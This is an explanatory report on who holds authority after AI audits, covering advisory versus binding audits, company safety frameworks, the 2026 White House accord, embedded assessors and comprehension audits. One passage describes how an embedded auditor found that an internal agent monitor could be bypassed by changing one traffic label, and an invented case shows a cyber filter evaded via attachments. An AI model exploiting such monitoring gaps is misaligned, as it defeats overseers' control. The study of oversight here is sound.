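# Who has authority after an AI audit: approving deployment, ordering repairs and upholding auditors' judgements

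## What an AI audit is and which decisions follow it

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The closest familiar equivalent is the financial audit, in which an outside firm checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion that investors, lenders and regulators can rely on. AI auditing is much younger. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces it as a field of study to a 2014 article. AI auditing does not yet have most of what accountants take for granted, such as agreed standards, official certification and a body that disciplines bad auditors.

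Companies have nonetheless begun to promise audits. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Meta's chief, Mark Zuckerberg, described its layers as internal risk reviews, then outside auditors, then boards of directors that independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Five dated commitments followed in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aims to convene an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the five commitments covers what a company must do if its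 auditor reports something bad.

### What auditors examine and what they produce

Researchers define an AI audit in slightly different ways, which matters when a decision depends on the result. Mökander and colleagues require an independent process of gathering and weighing evidence, followed by a report to the people concerned. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that an assessment counts as an audit only if it aims at accountability, meaning that it should inform a consequential judgement about the technology. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, want an audit to produce an outcome that readers can act on, such as a pass or a fail. They contrast this with a risk assessment, which typically ends in an open-ended list of concerns. A decision rule is easier to attach to a fail than to such a list.

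Auditors produce findings and opinions. A finding is a specific fault or gap, such as a safety filter letting through 31 of 200 forbidden test requests. Engineers who doubt it can run the requests again. An audit opinion is the auditor's overall conclusion, for instance that a company's safeguards are adequate for release. It rests partly on judgement, so engineers can't check it just by repeating a test.

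Audits also differ in what they examine. In an audit of a model, auditors test the trained system itself, usually before release. In an audit of a development process, they look at how people did the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an unusual audit of the second kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, without AI help, to find out whether any human understands it. These interviews could reveal a lack of understanding even when the model passes every test.

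An audit of an organisation is wider still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should cover information security, how the company uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if no customer uses it. The remedy becomes less obvious as the audit widens. A company can hold back a faulty model, but there may be no single release to hold back if the fault lies in how its executives weigh warnings.

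Here, "internal audit" means a unit inside the company that checks its controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. An outside auditor works for some other organisation. An embedded auditor is an outside auditor who works inside the company for months with access close to an employee's. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to this arrangement. But Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract with the audited company an internal auditor, and by that definition the firms that the accord's signatories are now hiring would all be internal. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that an outside audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces little follow-up.

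### Three decisions that people tend to run together

Approval is permission to train, use or release a system. Whoever gives it accepts a risk, much of it on other people's behalf, and the decision to accept that risk is only partly technical. Someone who agrees with an auditor's entire report can still think that the benefits of release outweigh the fault it describes.

Remediation means fixing a problem that an audit found and checking that the fix worked. It needs a person responsible for the repair, a deadline, and someone else to confirm the result. In Bodkin and colleagues' scheme, an executive would be responsible for the repair after a failed audit, and the auditors would return to verify it.

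Another decision is whether an auditor's disputed judgement stands. This is narrower than approving deployment. It involves questions such as whether the auditor tested the right version of the system, whether the criterion applied, and whether "serious" was a fair word for the gap. The answers should depend on the evidence, not on the launch date.

Decisions about approving deployment, ordering repairs and upholding an auditor's judgement can easily be made independently of one another. A company can accept a finding and release the product anyway, or delay the release even though it rejects the finding, perhaps because a large customer has heard about it. A regulator can order a repair and leave the product on sale until the repair is made. One body could in principle hold all three powers, but a developer would have reason to complain if the body that issued a finding also ruled on the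 objection to it.

Much of the writing on AI audits does not cover the decisions that follow an audit. Mökander and colleagues set out what auditors should examine, when, and by which criteria, but expressly leave aside who should do the auditing and how to ensure that action follows. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) treats enforcement after the audit as essential and assigns it to European institutions. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

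### Access, opinion and authority

Mökander and colleagues describe a scale of auditor access that runs from public information alone, through the model itself, to everything the developer can see. For frontier systems, meaning those within about a year of the state of the art, Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. This access would be proportional to the level of assurance (the degree of confidence) the audit is meant to provide. The full report would go to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

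None of this gives the auditor any authority. An auditor could know more about a model's faults than the chief executive does, and put a damning opinion in writing, yet have no power over the model's release. Governments can also have access without authority. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that seeks a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month gives officials time to examine a model, but they would need a separate grant of power to forbid its release. Conversely, a regulator could have full legal power to ban a product but no staff who can examine it.

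Raji and colleagues treat access, independence and action after the audit as separate features that the designer of an audit system must decide. They compared thirteen audit schemes, most of them from older fields such as nursing homes, organic food and company accounts. In twelve, the auditor can recommend or make changes, and in four, the contents of the audit must be made public. However, they group recommending changes and imposing them together, so we can learn little from the count about how often auditors can compel anything.

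The powers that a reviewer might hold run roughly from weak to strong:

| Power | What the reviewer may do | What the developer may still lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Report findings and recommend changes | Ignore the advice |
| Publish | Tell customers, investors or the public | Release, and put up with the criticism |
| Withhold a favourable opinion | Decline to state that the system meets the criteria | Release without the endorsement, unless a law or contract requires it |
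| Demand a written answer | Oblige a named manager or the board to reply with reasons | Reject the finding on the record |
| Veto | Refuse approval | Wait, appeal, or change the system |
| Order a repair | Name a fault to fix and a date | Choose the method, or appeal |
| Withdraw a licence | End the company's permission to operate | Appeal, or go to court |

An audit backed only by the first four powers is usually an advisory audit, which the company may lawfully decline to follow. With the last three, which begin with the veto, it becomes a binding audit, whose adverse result triggers a restriction that the company has to obey. The veto is also the first of these powers to carry stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. Someone can hold part of this authority without the rest, so a veto over releases does not let anybody interrupt training.

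The weaker powers, such as publishing findings, can still damage the reputation of an audited system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program for predicting which defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had no authority over the American justice system and could only publish its findings, which included evidence of racial bias.

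An auditor's power to withhold an opinion is the hardest to classify, because its effect depends entirely on rules outside the audit. In most places a developer can release a chatbot without anyone's endorsement. Verma and colleagues explain, however, that under the EU's AI Act some high-risk systems need an assessment before deployment from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. In those cases, a private firm can keep a product off the market by refusing to approve it.

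### A release in two weeks

Several parties could hold a share of these powers. Engineers build the system and normally carry out any repairs. Management sets the release date and, unless a rule provides otherwise, approves deployment. The board can overrule management, and internal audit reports to the board. The outside auditor has whatever powers the contract or the law provides. A deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, can decline to buy it or can switch it off. A regulator has the powers in its statute, and a court becomes involved when somebody sues or appeals, which is usually late in the process.

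An invented case shows how these decisions might conflict. A developer plans to release a model in two weeks. An outside auditor has been testing the component that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. The component screens what users type but not the files they attach, and the auditor gets answers to most forbidden requests by putting them in attachments. The auditor reports a serious gap. The team that built the component disputes this, arguing that a second system, which watches accounts for suspicious behaviour, would have caught a real attacker within an hour. The auditor ran the tests with that system switched off. A bank has already signed a contract to use the model from the release date.

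Anyone can check part of the auditor's conclusion by rerunning the tests with the second system on, but whether an hour is fast enough is a judgement. The auditor could make the final decision on that, as could the company's head of safety, internal audit, a regulator or an audit review board, which oversees auditors' work and rules on appeals against their findings. If the executive who promised the bank a date decides, the company is judging its own case.

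Whether the release goes ahead while the team and the auditor argue may matter more than who wins. If it goes ahead unless somebody rules against it, the team gains from every day of delay and has what it wanted after fourteen days. If the release waits, the auditor holds a temporary veto, even when the finding later turns out to be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues choose the second rule and keep restrictions in force during an appeal.

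The engineers know the component best, and they may see a quick fix, such as releasing the model with attachments disabled. Can they choose that themselves, or must the auditor agree? An auditor who designs the fix will end up checking their own work. For the same reason, independence rules in finance bar auditors from helping to prepare the statements they audit, as Raji and colleagues point out. A different firm or internal audit could verify the repair, if either can do it within the fortnight.

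Someone also has to decide who is told about the gap. The board probably should be. The bank would want to know, because it could postpone its own launch, but a confidentiality agreement may forbid the auditor from telling it. The company's own staff may also be using the model every day already, and a veto over its release would not stop that use.

Enforcement comes last. Even a binding decision to cancel a launch needs someone to carry it out. Bodkin and colleagues make the company's engineering and research leaders responsible for enforcing limits and have the auditors monitor compliance. If those leaders refuse, the auditor needs a board, a regulator or a court to turn to, and in a purely voluntary arrangement the board may be the only one.

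There are four positions on who should have the final say. The first is that the developer should decide, because it knows the system best and is accountable for the consequences, and that auditors should report what they find. The second is that independent auditors inside the company should be able to stop work themselves, because few other outsiders are close enough to catch a fault in time. The third is that a public authority should decide, because the risks fall on the public and only a government can enforce a refusal. The fourth is that the decision should go to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed and supervised by a government, in the hope of combining private expertise with public power.

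## The view that the developer decides and auditors report

Under the first of the four positions, the developer makes the final decision and every audit is advisory. Leading American developers already work roughly this way. The White House accord of September 2026 starts from the same premise, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026).

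People can hold this view without finding AI companies especially trustworthy. They need only think that auditors would do their own job worse if they also made the decision, or that the decision would fall to someone who knows less than the developer and would suffer less from a mistake.

### Why an auditor should only report

Accountants have long worried about auditors who make decisions for the clients they audit. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission judges whether an accounting firm is independent of a client, it considers, among other things, whether the firm would end up auditing its own work or acting as the client's management. The same problem would arise in AI if auditors had the final say on releasing a model. Suppose an auditor approved a model in March, and in September criminals used it to break into a hospital's computers. If the same auditor then examined whether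 the safeguards had been adequate, an honest finding that they were not would condemn its own decision.

An auditor with a veto has a stake in every model that is released, much as an auditor with full power of approval would. Although a veto only lets the auditor refuse, everyone knows that the auditor could have refused, so silence amounts to consent.

This is a good argument for separating auditing from approving. It doesn't show that the developer should do the approving, since a regulator or a second firm could do it without auditing its own decisions. The argument is also stronger against letting auditors design repairs than against letting them reject bad ones, because an auditor who rejects a repair hasn't designed its replacement.

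Supporters also argue that the developer knows more. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes President Trump telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which he called very complex. A better version of this argument is that the people who trained a model know which tests they skipped, which safeguard broke last month and which fixes are easy, while an auditor who visits for six weeks learns only some of this. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it while users change their behaviour. Developers constantly make decisions about their systems, many of them too small for outsiders to hear about.

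Deciding whether to approve a model also requires weighing its benefits, which auditors don't usually do. A model that finds security flaws, for example, helps the people who patch them as well as the people who exploit them. The public will blame an auditor who misses a dangerous fault but will rarely notice one who delays a useful product for six months, so auditors with the final say would have a personal reason to refuse approval too often.

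However, a company's staff may know more than an outsider would without that knowledge reaching the person who decides. Duball also relays a New York Times report about the months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack. According to the report, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity and the company ignored them. Emails that the newspaper saw show executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

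Liability is another argument for letting the developer decide. If a developer releases a harmful model, the victims can sue it and customers can leave. If an auditor could overrule the developer, each could blame the other. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is unclear how much liability AI developers carry. Duball reports that Anthropic warns investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of doubt about which laws apply to harm from chatbots. The suit over the Hugging Face incident may settle part of this, since the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the system acted autonomously. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that unsafe decisions by developers harm the American people, and that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would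 reduce the danger.

Even a perfect liability law would have limited effect, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage as a severe harm. OpenAI could survive a billion-dollar bill but could not compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, so the threat of lawsuits deters it from the worst outcomes less than the size of the harm would justify.

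The remaining argument is that companies will be more candid with auditors who can only advise. An engineer who knows that a remark could stop the launch will want a lawyer in the room, but may discuss half-understood problems with an auditor who has no such power. The experience of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives this some support: it has had deep access inside both OpenAI and Anthropic without any power to block a release. But nobody has compared advisory and binding audits of similar AI companies, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely open confidential material to financial auditors, to potential buyers and to penetration testers, whom they pay to attack their systems. Penetration testers only advise, but financial auditors can withhold an opinion that the company badly needs and still get to see the books,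 largely because securities law leaves a listed company little choice. So candour may depend less on how little power the auditor has than on what happens to a company that refuses access.

### The developer profits from release

The main objection to this position is that the developer earns money by releasing the model and usually loses some by waiting. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit motives among the obstacles to slowing AI down, along with domestic and foreign competition and resistance from President Trump. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock-market listings that could set records, although OpenAI said it would not list in 2026 while it worked on safety.

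The heads of these companies come close to conceding the point. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Each could in theory have slowed their own company that week. Huamani and Chan explain that the industry's proposals instead depend on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. An executive who feels unable to slow down unless rivals do too will find it hard to hold back one model on an auditor's advice.

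Supporters of this view reply that a developer's independent directors can overrule the executives who promised the launch. These directors have no management job and no bonus that depends on the launch date. Supporters also argue that published audit reports let customers, insurers and journalists punish a company that ignores its auditor.

They can also point to cases in which a company made a decision that was inconvenient for it. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. This means that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never put a model at that level before, and doing so obliged it to add stronger safeguards. This is evidence that self-imposed rules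 can constrain a company a little. But a company that classifies its own model also judges whether the extra safeguards are strong enough, and commercial pressure would do the most damage to that judgement.

How good the replies are depends on what the directors can actually stop, and on what the auditors can actually tell them.

### Who signs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, top leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. If a model's dangerous capability reaches the "High" level, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", the promise also covers development, whether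 or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

OpenAI wrote its newer governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down. When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it documents why and lists foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasoning. This document draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, "as available and appropriate", on input from outside experts, whose role is therefore essentially advisory.

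These rules leave the developer a lot of discretion. OpenAI says that finding a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. The company has sometimes used this discretion cautiously, treating a model as over the threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Under the same wording, different leadership could treat such a model as below the threshold.

By late 2026 the decisions had moved earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI aspires to make these documents safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November,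 describes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. The company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It paused some of its own work in 2026, and it has the technical means to carry out a refusal because a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Outsiders can contribute to all of these steps, but OpenAI still makes the decisions.

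The strongest check on OpenAI's management is the Safety and Security Committee, which owes some of its power to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They supervise charities, and OpenAI could not safely restructure its business in October 2025 over their objections. Under the terms they agreed with OpenAI, the committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the business. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider the company's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

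This amounts to a veto over releases, held by people who don't manage the company. It answers the profit objection better than anything in OpenAI's own frameworks. But at the time of the agreement, the boards of the foundation and the business overlapped almost completely. The exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Directors who meet every few weeks also get most of their information from management and its reviewers.

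Anthropic gives more authority to two executives, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version of that policy, staff compile a report on a model's capabilities and safeguards and collect comments on it, some from outside the company. The two executives then decide whether to deploy the model. If they choose to deploy, they first share the decision and the papers behind it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects directors. This gives the directors a chance to object before the release, but the policy does not require their consent.

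Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. The new version introduced regular public risk reports, some with outside review. It also dropped the company's earlier promise to hold back on its own whenever its safeguards were not ready, partly on the argument that one company stopping alone would not make the world safer. That may well be true, but the change still shows that a safety framework does little to constrain a company that can rewrite its terms.

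Google DeepMind uses committees to approve releases. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework define critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, its developers write a safety case, and general release waits until an internal governance body finds the case adequate. Google has named several councils that may do this, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence. An outsider could not easily tell from the framework which person would have to refuse a release.

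### How the published frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how complete such rules are. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The governance criteria include whether the company has named an owner for each main risk and defined a procedure for deciding whether to proceed or stop. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

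These marks assess documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The marks also predate the changes of 2026. But the two governance criteria matter a good deal for the view that developers should decide, because that view relies on someone being answerable for the decision, and "leadership" or "the appropriate body" doesn't really identify anyone. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, which was one of the most common gaps. An auditor can report that a model has reached a dangerous level, but if the company never wrote down what it would do at that level, it can continue development without breaking a commitment to pause.

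### Internal audit and the line to the board

Independent directors need a source of information other than the managers they supervise. In most large companies, internal audit is one such source. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains its place using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who support and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their work and usually reports to the board through the audit committee.

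The arrangement works because internal audit reports to the board. If the head of internal audit depended on the chief technology officer for a budget and a promotion, a damaging report about that officer's team could put both at risk. Reporting to the board reduces that risk. Internal auditors typically don't carry out repairs themselves, for the same reason that outside auditors don't.

An internal audit unit at OpenAI could have taken staff warnings to directors without going through the executives who wanted faster tests. Schuett suggests a role of this kind, as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett admits that senior management can capture the unit, and that its benefits depend on whether its staff can recognise bad practice. Finding people who can do so is probably harder in AI than in banking, since few people can both audit and judge an alignment test, and AI companies want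 to hire them for other jobs.

### The four layers of the White House accord

The two-page White House accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", turns much of this position into a plan. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its layers, and Free Press Journal quotes most of their wording.

| Layer | Who | Task | Must see that faults are repaired |
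|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teams that operate the controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems | No explicit duty |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Yes |
| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | No |
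| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversee the work and receive reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors | Yes |

The internal team must ensure that "any issues are remediated", and the board committee above it has a similar duty. The external auditor examines nearly the same things as the internal team but has no duty to follow up and no veto over training or release.

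In the invented case of a model two weeks from launch, the outside auditor would report that the safety component ignores attachments. The internal team would have to get this fixed, and the board committee would have to make sure they did. The accord calls for companies to resolve issues promptly, but if the engineers argue there is no issue, the auditor has no power to delay the launch. The committee could stop the launch if the company's own rules allow it and the report arrives in time.

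The second layer also combines duties in a way that is a little odd by the standards of internal audit. A team that must ensure repairs as well as check them can end up defending its own repairs. Companies could avoid this by having engineers make the repairs and the team only check them.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form its internal team and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committee should also have met by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that committee will review compliance with the accord.

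The order of these dates is a practical problem because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to test against, and the committee may meet before the auditor has found anything. A first meeting in January would then mostly check whether the arrangements are in place. It could still be useful, for instance if the directors decide there who calls them when an auditor reports something serious.

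Duball found no mechanism for enforcing the accord, only Trump's description of it as "morally binding". Mascellino adds that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though the text says it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Illinois, however, has its own audit law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

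Supporters can fairly answer that the companies agreed in one afternoon to more internal structure than Congress has required in years, and that they also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Even people who stand to gain from the accord have criticised it. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman has an interest in rules that favour accredited firms, but the worry is still reasonable. If a company may choose any evaluator, the board committee's main independent source of information could be a firm that management picked for being agreeable.

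### What an auditor can tell the board

Even an independent committee makes bad decisions if its auditors saw only what management showed them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess risks across the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They would let auditors take still less for granted, and at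 level 4 auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result.

In the invented case, a level 1 auditor might test the component that screens requests and report the gap in how it handles attachments, but would probably have to accept the company's word that its second system catches attackers within an hour. A level 2 auditor could check records of how quickly that system had caught attackers in the past and question the staff who respond to its alarms. It would take a level 4 auditor to rule out that someone had altered the records beforehand to make them look better.

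Even at level 4, the company would decide, which fits the view that developers should have the final say. Brundage and colleagues also propose several ways to make auditors' advice harder to distort. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of validating the company's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped holding, so a company couldn't keep citing an audit of an earlier model. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor.

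Brundage and colleagues report that, in current practice, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually through private contracts. Readers of the published results often can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. This weakens the argument that publication will discipline companies, because the company helps decide what the public reads. Full publication isn't a complete solution either, since a detailed report on a safety gap could teach attackers how to exploit it.

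Insurers and government buyers might supply some of the missing pressure on developers to act on audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to build audit requirements into procurement, above all for health and defence, and to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. A developer that ignored its auditor could then lose a defence contract. This would give audits some weight while leaving the company to decide whether to release a model, and it is perhaps the most promising proposal on this side of the debate. It would do less about models that a company uses only internally, because those have no buyers.

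### Evaluators inside the company

The companies have begun to let auditors see more. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he set out a plan for slowing the development of advanced AI and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. OpenAI made a similar commitment that month in its principles for third-party assessments.

OpenAI's arrangement is already under way. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four pilot assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, along with its safeguards and its systems for monitoring what models do. They have a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and can talk with employees. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, how the parties settle the scope of the work, and how long assessors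 wait before they publish.

This arrangement is close to ideal for someone who wants the developer to decide. The assessors learn much of what insiders know, which weakens the complaint that outsiders can't understand the models. They don't run the company, so they aren't auditing their own decisions. If the candour argument is right, staff should tell them things they wouldn't tell an inspector who could shut the company down.

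It also makes the position harder to sustain than a visiting audit does. The protocols include a procedure for disputes, but such disputes will probably be harder to settle than those over a report on a finished model. Assessors who spend months inside a company may see a problem during training, well before the board committee next meets. If they can only advise, they have to persuade the people running the training, who may have a deadline that week, to interrupt it.

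## The view that independent auditors inside the company should be able to stop work

Under this view, an embedded auditor who saw a serious problem during training could halt the run, or at least trigger a halt that the company had agreed to in advance.

Supporters point to flaws that embedded auditors have found. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting let an agent's work bypass the monitoring entirely. Nobody could have found this by testing a finished model from outside, and there was no point waiting for a release because the agents were already at work.

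Yet Charnock and colleagues don't propose that auditors should be able to stop anything. They want a senior employee to be formally accountable for the company's response, and they want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board and, as the practice matures, to government. The employee, the board and the government may each lawfully decide to do nothing.

Two papers from October 2026 go further. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to commit in advance to pausing work that fails a particular kind of audit. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor who can halt a short list of actions.

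### How a comprehension audit works

Comprehension audits test whether any human understands a piece of AI research. If researchers don't read what their AI systems produce, they are unlikely to notice a faked test or a botched experiment. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development. Leading a task here means doing most of it from a broad request while a human supervises and approves the result, which the human can do without understanding it.

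The auditors first learn the company's systems, much as a new engineer would. They then follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases, and select a "contribution" to audit. A contribution is a meaningful unit of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. Hundreds of AI agents may have produced it, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

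Auditors pick some contributions at random and others because they are important, or because a team's output has risen sharply while its reviewers now say little. They prepare without telling the team, which gets too little notice to learn the material from scratch before the meeting. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. For every important aspect, at least one person present must be able to explain the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions. The standard for experimental results is a little lower. Staff don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry could. They get credit only for what they understood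 when they did the work, and must say if they learned something later.

An invented example in the paper shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has built software that tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early. The leader says the software excludes it, but the software actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win on tests it never took. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every change and all the automated checks had passed.

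In a second invented example, an engineer repeats a test after getting a strange result, reports only the second result and can't properly justify leaving out the first. This team passes, because the engineer can say what the team did and what it still doesn't know. The auditors recommend more rigour but can't require it.

This power is therefore narrow. In the case of the model two weeks from launch, engineers who knew that their safety component ignored attachments could pass a comprehension audit, so someone else would have to stop the release.

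### What each grade triggers

| Result | What the auditors found | Who must see to the repair | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate understanding of everything important | Nobody, though the auditors may recommend improvements | Nothing |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical area, or knowledge lost when someone left | The responsible manager, by a deadline | No automatic pause |
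| Failure | A significant gap in something important | An executive, by a deadline | Work on the contribution, and release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use |
| Repeated failures, or one affecting a critical system | A pattern, or a more dangerous gap | Company leaders, who must also roll back affected releases and add safeguards | All releases by the responsible unit |

The restrictions end when the auditors have verified the repair, or if the team wins an appeal.

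This partly answers the worry that an auditor with a veto ends up auditing its own decisions. The auditors grade the team's understanding, and a rule the company wrote beforehand determines what happens next. They never weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and a pass doesn't approve a release. But someone still has to judge whether a gap is "significant", and the auditors will know how much depends on that judgement.

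The larger weakness is that the company's leaders enforce these restrictions, while the auditors only monitor compliance. If the head of research lets a team carry on, the auditors can complain to the audit review board. Depending on the version of the scheme, that board might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. If the board is internal, a failing grade is only as binding as the company's safety framework, which the company can rewrite.

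### How many audits it takes to find a failure

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen contributions auditors would have to examine to have a good chance of finding at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The numbers follow from basic probability. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, one random audit ends in a pass with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* audits all end in passes with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For auditors to have a chance *p* of finding at least one failure, that second number can be no higher than 1 − *p*. Solving for *n* gives

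n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole audit. For the bottom right cell, *f* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.99. The top of the fraction is ln(0.01), or −4.605, and the bottom is ln(0.75), or −0.2877. Dividing gives 16.01, so the auditors need 17 audits. (Sixteen would give them a 98.998% chance.)

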